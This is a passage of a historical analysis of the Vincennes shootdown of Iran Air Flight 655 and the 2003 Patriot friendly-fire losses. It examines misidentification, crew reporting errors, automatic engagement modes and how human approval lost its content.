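The F-14 label started with one IFF reading. The identification supervisor's console queried aircraft within a small area around a chosen point, known as the range gate. He selected Flight 655 as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The gate stayed near the airfield as the airliner flew on, because an operator had to move it by hand. That morning a layer of air over the sea was trapping radio signals and carrying them unusually far. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered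 the query in Mode II, the military mode, with code 1100, though nobody has established which aircraft sent it. American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

There was already evidence against the reading. The ship's computer was querying tracks once a minute in several modes, including Mode II, and the only code it received from Flight 655 was the civilian 6760. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track reports to the officers, repeated the query after hearing about the F-14 and also got only the civilian mode. But Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes, so these replies didn't rule out a fighter, and the one military reply seemed more informative than all the civilian ones.

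Several operators also believed the ship's signals intelligence room had reported F-14s taking off, but the man on duty there denied it. Fogarty thought the room had probably raised the first alert, while Crist noted the denial and didn't rely on it. If the denial is true, the crew may have taken one mistaken reading for two reports that confirmed each other.

### Why silence proved so little

The captain counted the unanswered warnings as a reason to fire. The crew of an attacking F-14 would presumably have stayed silent, but the airliner's crew also had good reasons not to answer.

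The ship sent many of its warnings on a military frequency. In its briefing, the task force told arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer there. Flight 655 could have received the warnings on the civilian frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't listening to it, because he was climbing and had to talk to two air traffic control centers. Even if he was listening, he might not have known the warnings were for him, because the Vincennes addressed them to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and did not give the transponder code. Only the last warning on that frequency, which the USS Sides sent at 06:53, mentioned the code. On the military frequency, the Vincennes called the aircraft an "Iranian fighter" and later an "Iranian F-14."

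There was hardly time to ask air traffic control about the flight. American ships in the Gulf had one radio of the right kind, which they kept on the distress frequency, and retuning it could take an hour. Accounts disagree on how many warnings there were. Fogarty's summary gives five military and four civilian warnings. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, gives seven and three. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci spoke of twelve.

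At 20 miles, Rogers ordered his crew to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft as another kind of warning. A fighter pilot would normally notice this and might turn away, but airliners don't usually carry the equipment to detect it. The recorded button presses also suggest the radar did not come on until after Rogers had turned the firing key. The missile supervisor requested it more than twenty times, but the system blocked the requests because the officer who had to authorize it had not finished the steps. The air-warfare adviser still remembered the aircraft veering toward the Montgomery after Rogers gave the radar order, but on the tapes its course stayed within about ten degrees throughout.

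At 06:51, about three minutes before Captain Rogers turned the key, one officer noticed the aircraft slowly climbing through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR," meaning a commercial airliner, to Rogers and the adviser. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. Crowe says that nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

### What it took to launch

The rules loaded into the ship's computer are still partly secret. The Department of Defense's 1988 public copy leaves the whole section on combat-system doctrine blank, but the fuller version restores most of it. One rule labeled tracks as enemies only if they flew above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, which no airliner does. The first item is still blank. It may well cover launching missiles, since none of the readable items does.

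The recorded sequence is still fairly clear. At 06:52 the officer coordinating the ship's air defense began assigning a weapon to the track, but he kept pressing "engage" or "assign" at the prompt to select a weapon. Rogers turned the key at 06:54:05. Three seconds later the coordinator pressed the correct button, "Standard missile." The missile supervisor asked him to confirm the order aloud, got his answer, and pressed "firing authorize" at 06:54:19. The first missile launched three seconds later.

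This looks like one of the Aegis settings that require consent. Under the fully automatic Auto-Special setting, the system would not have needed anyone to select a weapon or press the last button, so it would not have waited while a coordinator repeatedly pressed the wrong button. The ship's one working close-in gun was in automatic mode, but the crew had set it to "hold fire."

The crew therefore had several chances to stop. By 06:54, however, the later steps only confirmed that the captain had given an order. The missile supervisor asked whether he should fire, but nobody rechecked the aircraft's identity.

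### Five minutes, four minutes or one

Official figures for the captain's time to decide range from less than one minute to almost five. Fogarty counted about 3 minutes and 40 seconds from when Rogers learned of a possible threat to his decision. Crowe put the same interval at less than five minutes and Crist at about four, both consistent with Fogarty's count. Crist also gave a figure of less than one minute, but it covers only the end of that interval, when the aircraft was nearing 10 miles and Rogers had to choose. For most of the time before that, his attention was on the gunboats and the jammed gun.

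The longer totals also have different end points. Crist's 7 minutes and 5 seconds runs from first detection to the decision to fire, while Fogarty's timeline gives 7 minutes and 8 seconds from detection to the missile's impact. The missile hit 38 seconds after Rogers turned the key, so the two totals cannot share a starting point. If the turn of the key marks the decision, Crist's figure puts detection at 06:47:00 and Fogarty's puts it at 06:47:35. The difference matters little to the case, but "seven minutes" is misleading as the captain's decision time because it includes more than three minutes in which he didn't know about the aircraft.

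### How the approval lost its content

Rogers did not normally read the small screen at his station that listed a track's altitude, speed and codes because, he said, his operators were better trained to read it. Four large displays in front of him showed the tactical picture, but they couldn't show altitude, and he had set his own to follow the gunboats. He therefore relied on what people told him about the aircraft.

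Captain Rogers relied most on his air-warfare adviser, an officer who had served on the ship for five years. Rogers had reorganized the watch for the Gulf so that this officer sat beside him. The adviser ran the air picture under "command by negation," in which a subordinate acts unless the commander objects. So although firing the missiles required Rogers's consent, he had only a veto over much of the work that led up to that decision.

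The adviser did not check either. In the last minute and 40 seconds he told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft had left its route and was descending rapidly toward the ship. Crist pointed out that the screen directly in front of the adviser would have shown it climbing. The adviser explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," meaning colleagues he had found reliable.

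Two altitude readings ten seconds apart would have shown whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, even within Crist's final minute. The crew reported that it was losing 1,000 feet for each mile it flew, which at 385 knots is about 1,070 feet in ten seconds. The tapes show it gaining 580 feet in the 22 seconds before launch, or about 260 feet in ten seconds. But someone had to think of looking twice, because a single reading of 12,000 feet doesn't show which way an aircraft is going.

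Normally the air-defense coordinator would have assessed the track himself and caught a bad report, but the reorganization had also left him working mostly as a console operator. The officer in the post that day had not completed his qualification for it. The adviser also spoke for the ship on the radio to the task force, which Fogarty thought had made it harder for the adviser to form his own view of the aircraft.

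Admiral Less's approval added almost nothing to the evidence. At 06:51 the adviser told him that an Iranian F-14 was closing and that the ship intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. He could judge whether firing on an attacking F-14 was justified, but he had no working data link to show him the track, so he couldn't check that the aircraft was an attacking F-14. An admiral's agreement may make a captain surer of the facts, even when the admiral got those facts from the captain's own ship.

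Rogers later gave investigators a list of 16 considerations behind his decision, but most of them applied equally to an airliner on that route. The aircraft came from Bandar Abbas, flew toward the ship, didn't answer, gave off no radar signals that the ship could detect, and was a few miles from the center of its 20-mile-wide corridor. Others, such as the intelligence warnings, concerned the general situation. Only a few items, chiefly the Mode II reply and the descent, pointed to an attacking fighter, and those were wrong.

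The ship's orders described a suicide attack as the most serious threat and warned that the attacker might behave normally until the last moment. This made it still harder for the crew to treat normal behavior as evidence that the aircraft was harmless. Crowe defended Rogers on similar grounds. He said the captain had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came." It is hard to see what proof could have come in four minutes. The pilot wasn't listening, and a disguised attacker could also have used a civilian code, flown in a civilian corridor and climbed steadily.

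Fogarty wrote that the captain, Rogers, "might not have engaged" if he had used only the information in his command system. Without the crew's spoken reports, Rogers would have had no indication that the aircraft was descending or had sent a Mode II reply. But "might" seems right, because Aegis could not tell an Airbus from a fighter, and an operator had labeled the track "assumed enemy" in the system.

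Crowe thought that neither error was critical. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile because it was unidentified and approaching. This argument is somewhat persuasive given the orders, but it fits less well with what Rogers did when the aircraft was 20 miles away. He had permission to fire and his adviser wanted him to, but he waited because the aircraft was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. He was evidently still open to evidence at that point. Crist, who also thought the decision to fire was correct given what Rogers knew, wrote that the adviser's last report of a descent "may have been pivotal."

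### The frigate that judged the same aircraft harmless

The USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked Flight 655 from shortly after takeoff. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, heard the Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14. His crew pointed a fire-control radar at it and saw no reaction. They detected no fighter radar signals from it, and their instruments showed it climbing. Carlson decided it was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane to the west.

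Two of his sailors read a code in the 6700 range and recognized the aircraft as the regular service that crews called the "Haj" flight. They said they told the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement in the room and yelling about a commercial airliner shortly before the launch.

The Sides had no better equipment than the Vincennes and no more time, so lack of time alone can't explain the mistake. The crew of the Sides was in a much easier position, however. The aircraft was flying past the Sides but straight at the Vincennes. The Sides was not in a gunfight, and a wrong guess by Carlson would have put his ship at less risk.

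It's also unclear how firmly Carlson had identified the aircraft. Cox writes that Carlson judged it to be an airliner. The Department of Defense lists his reasons for calling it a "non-threat," including the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the distance at which the aircraft would pass. Those reasons would have held even for a real F-14, so Carlson may have doubted that the aircraft was an F-14 without having to settle the question.

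He did not pass his assessment on. According to Cox, he assumed that the Vincennes had the better picture because its radar was far more powerful. In fact the two radars agreed, and the Vincennes's crew believed something that their own ship's data contradicted.

### Why did people report a descent?

Crowe called the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake." Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested scenario fulfillment, in which a person convinced of what is happening may discard facts that don't fit and imagine ones that do. The information coordinator was sure that he was watching an F-14 attack, and an attacking aircraft would be expected to descend. He worried that the officers were losing track of the aircraft during the gunfight, so he called out reports whenever there was a gap in the talk on the internal circuit. Toward the end he was reportedly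 yelling.

This theory would explain why the mistakes supported the same belief, with people also remembering a sharp turn and a higher speed. But the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and the theory can explain almost any error that matches what someone believed.

Fogarty mentions a simpler possibility, that the coordinator mixed up range and altitude or that listeners mistook one for the other. As the aircraft approached, its range fell through 15, 14, 13 and 12 miles, while its altitude was 11,000 or 12,000 feet. Anyone who mistook the range in miles for the altitude in thousands of feet would have heard the aircraft losing exactly 1,000 feet per mile, the rate that Crist says the crew reported. Stress and a firm belief that the aircraft was an F-14 would have made the mix-up easier to accept, so the two explanations are compatible.

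A third explanation is that the airliner's first track number was reused for another aircraft. The Vincennes initially tracked the airliner as 4474, while the Sides tracked it as 4131. At 06:48 the Vincennes's computer identified the two tracks as the same aircraft and kept 4131. Three minutes later the British warship HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. Cox writes that Rogers then asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the strike aircraft.

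In her master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) used regression and correlation analysis to compare the recorded data with the crew's recollections. Her results supported Rogers, who blamed the track number and a second aircraft, and she concluded that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought. She drew partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but she worked from the unclassified report, which left out the entries on how the track number was reassigned.

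Those entries strengthen her case. At 06:52 someone on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the tapes show that aircraft flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered Flight 655 doing 445 or 450 knots, although it never went much above 385. Fogarty ruled out a track mix-up because the data link had never assigned one number to two aircraft at the same time. But his finding concerns only the computers, so someone could still have asked about the old track number.

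The timing only partly supports this explanation. The system dropped track number 4474 forty seconds after the crew member had looked at it. The explanation could account for why some operators thought the aircraft was descending at 20 to 25 miles, but it is less convincing for the final reports, which came when the number was out of use or nearly so.

All these explanations depend on memories that are demonstrably unreliable. Several people recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet before or at launch. The tapes show that after its climb the airliner passed that height only once, as falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit. The internal circuit that carried the reports of descent is not listed among those the ship recorded, so the timing of the reports is also uncertain. According to Crowe, the first one reached the captain 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. The coordinator remembered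 reporting a descent when the airliner was 11 miles away, possibly again at 10 miles, and again at 9. If he was right about the first distance, he made that report a few seconds after Rogers had turned the key. The captain and his adviser both remembered hearing of a descent before the decision, so someone probably did report one, but the reports may not have come in the dramatic sequence usually described.

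The equipment made each of these errors easier to make. A range gate that followed the selected aircraft would have prevented the false Mode II reading, and Fogarty recommended looking into one. If the large displays had shown altitude, everyone in the room could have checked the coordinator's reports. The smaller screens did show the correct altitude, so the large displays were not the main cause, but they help explain how so many people could be wrong together.

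### The dispute over blame

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended that nobody be disciplined. But Crist issued the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, a mild reprimand that does not go on an officer's record, for failing to make sure that what he told the captain was accurate. Crowe opposed the letter, and Carlucci ordered Crist to withdraw it. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his service in command.

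Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, arguing that its boats had started the fighting and its authorities had let an airliner fly into it. The second charge has some merit, since Iranian military authorities had warned the tower at Bandar Abbas about fighting in the past, but this time nobody warned Flight 655. Crowe also called the aircrew's failure to monitor the distress frequency negligent, a harsher judgment than Fogarty's remark about a busy pilot.

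The first charge looks weaker in the fuller version of the report, which states that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight. The 1988 copy leaves that line blank, and Crowe had told the press that the ship was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. The ship's rules allowed it to pursue attackers who still posed an imminent threat, so its position doesn't settle who was at fault. But its position was clearly relevant to Iran's responsibility, and readers in 1988 didn't know it.

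Cox describes Rogers as unusually aggressive. His ship was nicknamed "robo-cruiser," and he had repeatedly lobbied Less for a more active role. That morning he took it 50 miles from its assigned station, and his squadron commander ordered him back. He turned north again when the helicopter reported gunfire. Cox thinks the burst of about ten rounds ahead of the helicopter was probably a warning, and says the gunboats were not attacking merchant ships at the time. Some officers on other ships believed Rogers had created his own emergency. Carlson made that criticism in print in 1989, and in 1992 *Newsweek* accused the Navy of covering up where the ship had been.

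This criticism is more about the hour before the airliner took off than the seven minutes after. A less aggressive captain might have been farther away and not distracted by a gunfight. But Rogers was not reckless in how he handled the airliner. He held fire until it was well inside the 20 miles at which he had permission to shoot, and Fogarty credited him for waiting.

The button presses, the radio calls and the crew's first report after firing, that they had destroyed an F-14, all indicate that the attack was a mistake. Iran has always maintained that it was deliberate. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled the case in 1996 without a judgment.

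Another passage missing from the 1988 copy shows that Crist faulted the orders as well as his officers. He approved the finding that Rogers had decided correctly, but directed the task force to correct its instruction to assume that "all" tracks from Iran were enemies.

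## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003?

Between 22 March and 2 April 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot missiles destroyed a British jet and then an American one, killing the three people in them. The Patriot crews believed their screens, which showed the jets as enemy missiles, whereas the Vincennes's crew had correct data on their screens but believed something else. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery that was tracking him.

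According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, Patriot batteries were in the invasion to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signal. Crews were therefore supposed to act against missiles but had little reason to shoot at an unidentified aircraft. Wrongly classifying a friendly jet as a missile was enough to make it a target.

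### A descent that looked like an attack

The fullest public account of the first loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Tornado, a two-seat strike jet, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 02:48 local time on 23 March (22 March in Greenwich time), when it had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. The pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, died instantly.

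The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado started down, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed one coming directly at the battery. The crew thought they were the target. An IFF query got no reply, and they launched. They had about one minute to decide, roughly a quarter of the time Captain Rogers had on the Vincennes. *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (The Times, 2004) also gives the one-minute figure.

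The board named eight contributing factors without ranking them. The first was the classification criteria, which were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. The board thought they should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria help a system that may be deployed anywhere recognize unexpected missiles, but they also make it more likely to mistake a descending jet for a missile. In this war the coalition knew a good deal about Iraq's weapons and was flying well over a thousand sorties a day, so narrower criteria would probably have been better.

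The rules of engagement added no further check on the system's classification. They let the crew fire in self-defense at an anti-radiation missile, so the crew was following the rules when it acted on the computer's label. The board found that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as such a missile.

The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado had completed this training, which covered generic threats and spent little time on Iraq's weapons or on recognizing false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But that is easier to say in hindsight, because if the track had been a real missile, waiting would have let it get closer to the crew's own radar.

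### Every other way of identifying the jet was missing

A working transponder would have prevented the shot. The Tornado's Mode IV equipment had passed a ground check before the engines started, and there is evidence that the navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. A British air defense unit that regularly queried departing aircraft didn't report this one or log a fault, so nobody warned the crew.

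The most likely explanation for the transponder failure was a loss of power that the cockpit warning might not show. The crew could follow the procedures for flying home without a working transponder only if they knew it had failed, and the board called the written instructions for such flights misleading. The board concluded that the navigator had not switched the transponder off, either by accident or on purpose, but soldiers in other Patriot units had first heard that the two men killed had failed to turn their equipment on.

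Coalition aircraft also used Mode I, a simple unencrypted code. The battery had not loaded the Mode I codes, which the board counted as another contributing factor. How much this mattered is unclear, because if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado would not have replied in Mode I either.

Someone who already knew where the Tornado was would have had a better chance of preventing the shootdown. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no data link to battalion headquarters and spoke to it by radio through a neighboring battery. Their only picture of the airspace came from their own radar. The board thought a wider picture would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

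In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT master's thesis, McCarthy (2013) examines why so many safeguards were missing at once. He treats an accident as a failure of control and asks, at each level of command, which safety rule someone should have enforced, what that person knew, and why the decision made sense at the time. He found that the battery depended on one means of identification, Mode IV, and that relaying a question by voice would have taken too long with a missile apparently on its way. Commanders had chosen to let the battery operate this way because nearby troops needed protection from Iraqi missiles.

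McCarthy also found that, even without the data link, headquarters could have read narrower classification criteria over the radio for the crew to type in, and the crew could have entered the Mode I codes by hand. These points count against treating the delayed shipment as the cause. However, he took nearly all his facts from the Ministry of Defence summary, so his thesis offers an independent interpretation but little new evidence.

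The last of the larger factors was the Tornado's return route. The aircraft followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the planners had set these without accounting for the positions of the Patriot batteries, even though the air and land headquarters had liaison officers with each other. As a result, the Tornado descended toward a battery in a way that the battery's computer classified as an attack.

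Investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined. The British coroner, however, called the navigator's death "entirely avoidable," as BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports. Both findings can be right because most of the failures were outside the crew's control.

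### Did a person authorize the shot?

The British summary says the battery was "operating autonomously," meaning that it was working without its normal connection to battalion headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) changed this to "autonomous mode," which sounds as if the computer fired by itself. The battery could have been in either engagement mode.

The official wording suggests that the crew decided to fire. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile and had a minute to decide "whether to engage." Central Command also says the crew fired. This would be an odd way to describe an automatic launch, although an official could conceivably use such wording if the crew had a veto and let the shot go ahead.

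The Defense Science Board, however, describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as largely automatic. Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, units put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode, which implies that automatic mode was already normal. But he says the batteries in the later F/A-18 case were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. If the Tornado battery had the same setting, firing at an anti-radiation missile would still have needed someone's consent.

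So a person probably authorized the shot, though the published summaries don't include the battery's operating mode. If so, the Tornado and Airbus shootdowns were similar despite the different equipment, because in both cases someone with the power to refuse approved firing on a misidentified aircraft.

Automatic fire was certainly in use elsewhere that day. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a Military.com item about the work of the Texas television reporter Robert Riggs, quotes a log of the air battle from some 12 hours before the Tornado was lost and two people died. A battery had "auto engaged a spurious track," and the missile left before the crew could override it. There was no real target, but the launch was a strong warning of the risk to friendly aircraft.

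### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radiation missile, which wrecked the radar's dish but hurt nobody. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003) quotes a Washington Post report that the battery had been preparing to fire.

It isn't clear what the pilot thought he was shooting at. The Defense Science Board says he took the radar for an enemy missile system. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortars and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to use the veto, but StrategyPage gives no source for the claim.

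Either way, the pilot faced a problem similar to the Patriot crews'. He could tell that a radar was tracking him, but he may not have known whose it was, and waiting to find out could have killed him. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on other aircrews who dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), maneuvered hard and made frantic calls to get a Patriot to break its lock. Central Command called the Tornado and F-16 incidents "separate and distinct" but said it was considering procedural changes, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*.

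### Missiles that did not exist

By the end of March, Patriot crews had seen many false missiles. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes an incident he saw while living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion. Soldiers in its operations center were watching what looked like an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers later told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

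The battalion sent daily reports of the false tracks up the chain of command, and its commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer could not reproduce the tracks for crews to practice on. A battery in Jordan had the same problem before the war, but an internal Army review found that nobody passed its experience on to the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The Army also did not tell pilots about the false tracks. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, knew only that a Patriot had destroyed the Tornado, and he wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries."

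Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft before the war, twice in a March 2000 exercise and again in an April 2002 simulation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) adds that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying tracks. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Software upgrades didn't fully fix this, and the findings were never added to operator training.

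### How an order to get ready fired two missiles

After the Tornado's loss, units adopted a safeguard, and by April they were keeping their launchers on standby. This precaution would have stopped the spurious shot recorded in the log, when the crew's only protection was to override a launch already under way.

Just after midnight on 2 April, White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and were near Karbala in central Iraq. Below them the Army was advancing through a gap where it had been told in prewar intelligence briefings to expect missiles with chemical warheads. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the main steps from Central Command's short published summary of what followed.

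One Patriot battery reported White's jet as an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected what appeared to be a missile heading for it and the troops around it. Because each report made the others look more reliable, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile," according to the summary.

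According to Riggs's unnamed Army sources, the track on the screen of the second battery, called Echo, did not resemble any false missile the crew had seen before. Several batteries appeared to be following it, and the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. The crew was used to dismissing false tracks but had reason to think this one was real.

The command post's tactical director, the officer running the battalion's air battle, then ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and fired two missiles.

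The fault lay partly in using the same order to mean either preparing to fire or firing.

Standby held back shots only until someone wanted the launchers ready. An officer is most likely to want that when a threat has just appeared, which is also when the computer is most likely to have a target waiting. Standby was supposed to allow time for a second look, but no one had to check anything before lifting it. A rule that someone must first read out the track's speed or switch the battery to semi-automatic would have made the pause useful.

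According to Riggs, the operators could press a tab for more track data, which would have shown whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The order had, he writes, "cocked the gun," and the missiles launched before anyone checked the data.

The accounts differ slightly on what the command post ordered. The Washington Post paraphrases the summary as saying that the command post ordered two missiles launched, which would make the shot deliberate. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary, which says that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that two interceptors were launched. The quoted wording fits Hawley's version better. The summary also says that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but it doesn't explain how.

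Even so, the misunderstanding may not have changed the outcome. According to the same summary, the command post's staff had to launch quickly against what they took for an Iraqi missile. Without the misunderstanding, they might well have ordered a shot a few seconds later. That delay could have saved White only if someone had used it to check the speed.

About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screen showed the second F/A-18 as an unknown object and then suddenly as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that the officers there had orders to launch but held off to examine the flight data, and that they had more time to do so because they were farther from the front. The pilot returned safely. The next day, Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command post. The crew had authority to fire but didn't because they no longer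 trusted the system.

That contrasts strongly with the Tornado battery, which was also cut off but fired. The account rests on anonymous sources, though, and they got at least one thing wrong. They told Riggs that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both say it appeared as an anti-radiation missile.

### The ten seconds after launch

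A later Army board of inquiry recommended a general officer reprimand, a formal written rebuke from a general, for the tactical director. The board faulted him less for the order than for not aborting the missiles in flight, because it decided there had been enough evidence to do so.

Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He argues that in both shoot-downs the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, that the command climate encouraged it, and that the crews had an exaggerated belief in the system's reliability. He also doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. Riggs's account supports him on this point, because it describes a jubilant crew and a screen showing a destroyed missile.

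The short time available also supports Hawley. White radioed that he saw the missiles launch. His father, citing Navy officials, said in interviews that the missiles destroyed the jet in less than 10 seconds. In that time the tactical director would have had to realize that his order had fired the missiles, find the evidence against a track that two batteries and his own staff had confirmed, and order the abort. The board may have been right that the evidence existed, but he probably had too little time to use it.

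It is not clear what became of the reprimand. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman said that "no disciplinary action was warranted." The simplest explanation is that someone higher up rejected the recommendation. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want the soldiers punished. He blamed the Army for not telling other pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

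### Where could the false missile have come from?

Central Command says that the crews mistook White's jet for a missile. In his 2017 paper, Hawley says instead that the computer showed a missile where there was nothing, and that investigators later attributed this false track to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own seeker at the end of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. The seeker found White's F/A-18 while searching for a ballistic missile.

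Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a longtime critic of Patriot, suggested a mechanism that would make both accounts partly true. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposes that the batteries' radars were confusing one another. A radar measures distance by timing an echo:

distance = speed of light × time for the echo to return ÷ 2

Two Patriot radars of the same kind can produce a false target when both illuminate the same jet. The first radar locates the jet correctly from the echo of its own pulse. If a pulse from the second radar bounces off the jet slightly later, the first radar may process that echo as its own too. It then shows a second object in the same direction as the jet but farther away. With the 0.1-millisecond delay in Postol's example, the false object appears 15 km beyond the jet (300,000 km/s × 0.0001 s ÷ 2).

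Because the radar points upward, an object farther away along the same line is also higher. In an invented example, a jet is flying at an altitude of 9 km, 5 km from the radar along the ground, and moving away at 250 meters per second. Its straight-line distance from the radar is √(9² + 5²), or 10.3 km. The ghost appears on the same line, 25.3 km from the radar, so its altitude is 9 × 25.3 ÷ 10.3, or about 22 km, far above where jets fly. Ten seconds later, the jet is still at 9 km, but the ghost has dropped to 20.5 km and moved nearly 5 km farther out. It appears to be diving at about 500 meters per second, twice the jet's speed.

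With a fixed delay, a ghost like this descends only while the jet flies away. The delay has to shrink from one pulse to the next for the ghost to fall toward the radar, as the missile on Echo's screen seemed to. Two radars that pulse at slightly different rates could produce this shrinking delay. Postol claims that for certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's altitude, speed and rate of descent are close to those of a short-range ballistic missile such as Iraq's Al Samoud.

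If he is right, agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence of a missile than the operators thought. They treated reports from several radars as independent confirmation. But these false missiles appear only when at least two radars are looking at the same patch of sky, so having more batteries in range would have produced more of them. People on the Vincennes may also have counted one mistaken reading twice.

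Postol called his radar-interference theory an informed guess, and it has gaps. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that in April 2003 he had instead suggested that the fault might lie in how Patriot interpreted IFF replies. Two radars interfering with each other would also tend to show false targets in different places, which leaves unexplained why the batteries appeared to be tracking the same missile. In MIT Technology Review's account of the theory, the false targets became correlated with real aircraft nearby, which might explain it. The theory isn't needed to explain the Tornado shootdown, because the software misclassified a real aircraft that was descending.

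### How the official record judges Patriot

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The first was in IFF, where Mode IV had "performed very poorly," as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. With about 60 Patriot units operating among 41,000 coalition flights, batteries may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen somewhere. This finding fits the Tornado shootdown well, but it fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well if Hawley is right, because a track with no object behind it has no transponder to answer.

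The second cause was poor sharing of information. Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar planes lacked the links and track-matching software to pass data to one another and agree on what each track was, although people tended to assume that they did both. A battery could be "very much alone." In the F/A-18 case, though, the batteries and their command post were in contact, and this strengthened the mistake. More sharing helps only if someone on the network has better information, such as an air controller who knows where the Navy's jets are.

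The third was that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and the Army trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, and there were thousands of friendly flights for each one.

The same board judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success." Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. Using data from other sensors, the board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) leaves out the "probable" and claims nine intercepts out of nine. Iraq also fired missiles that Patriot never engaged, and the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record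 in Iraq War* notes that the Army did not fully explain why. Some may have been heading for places that no battery was defending.

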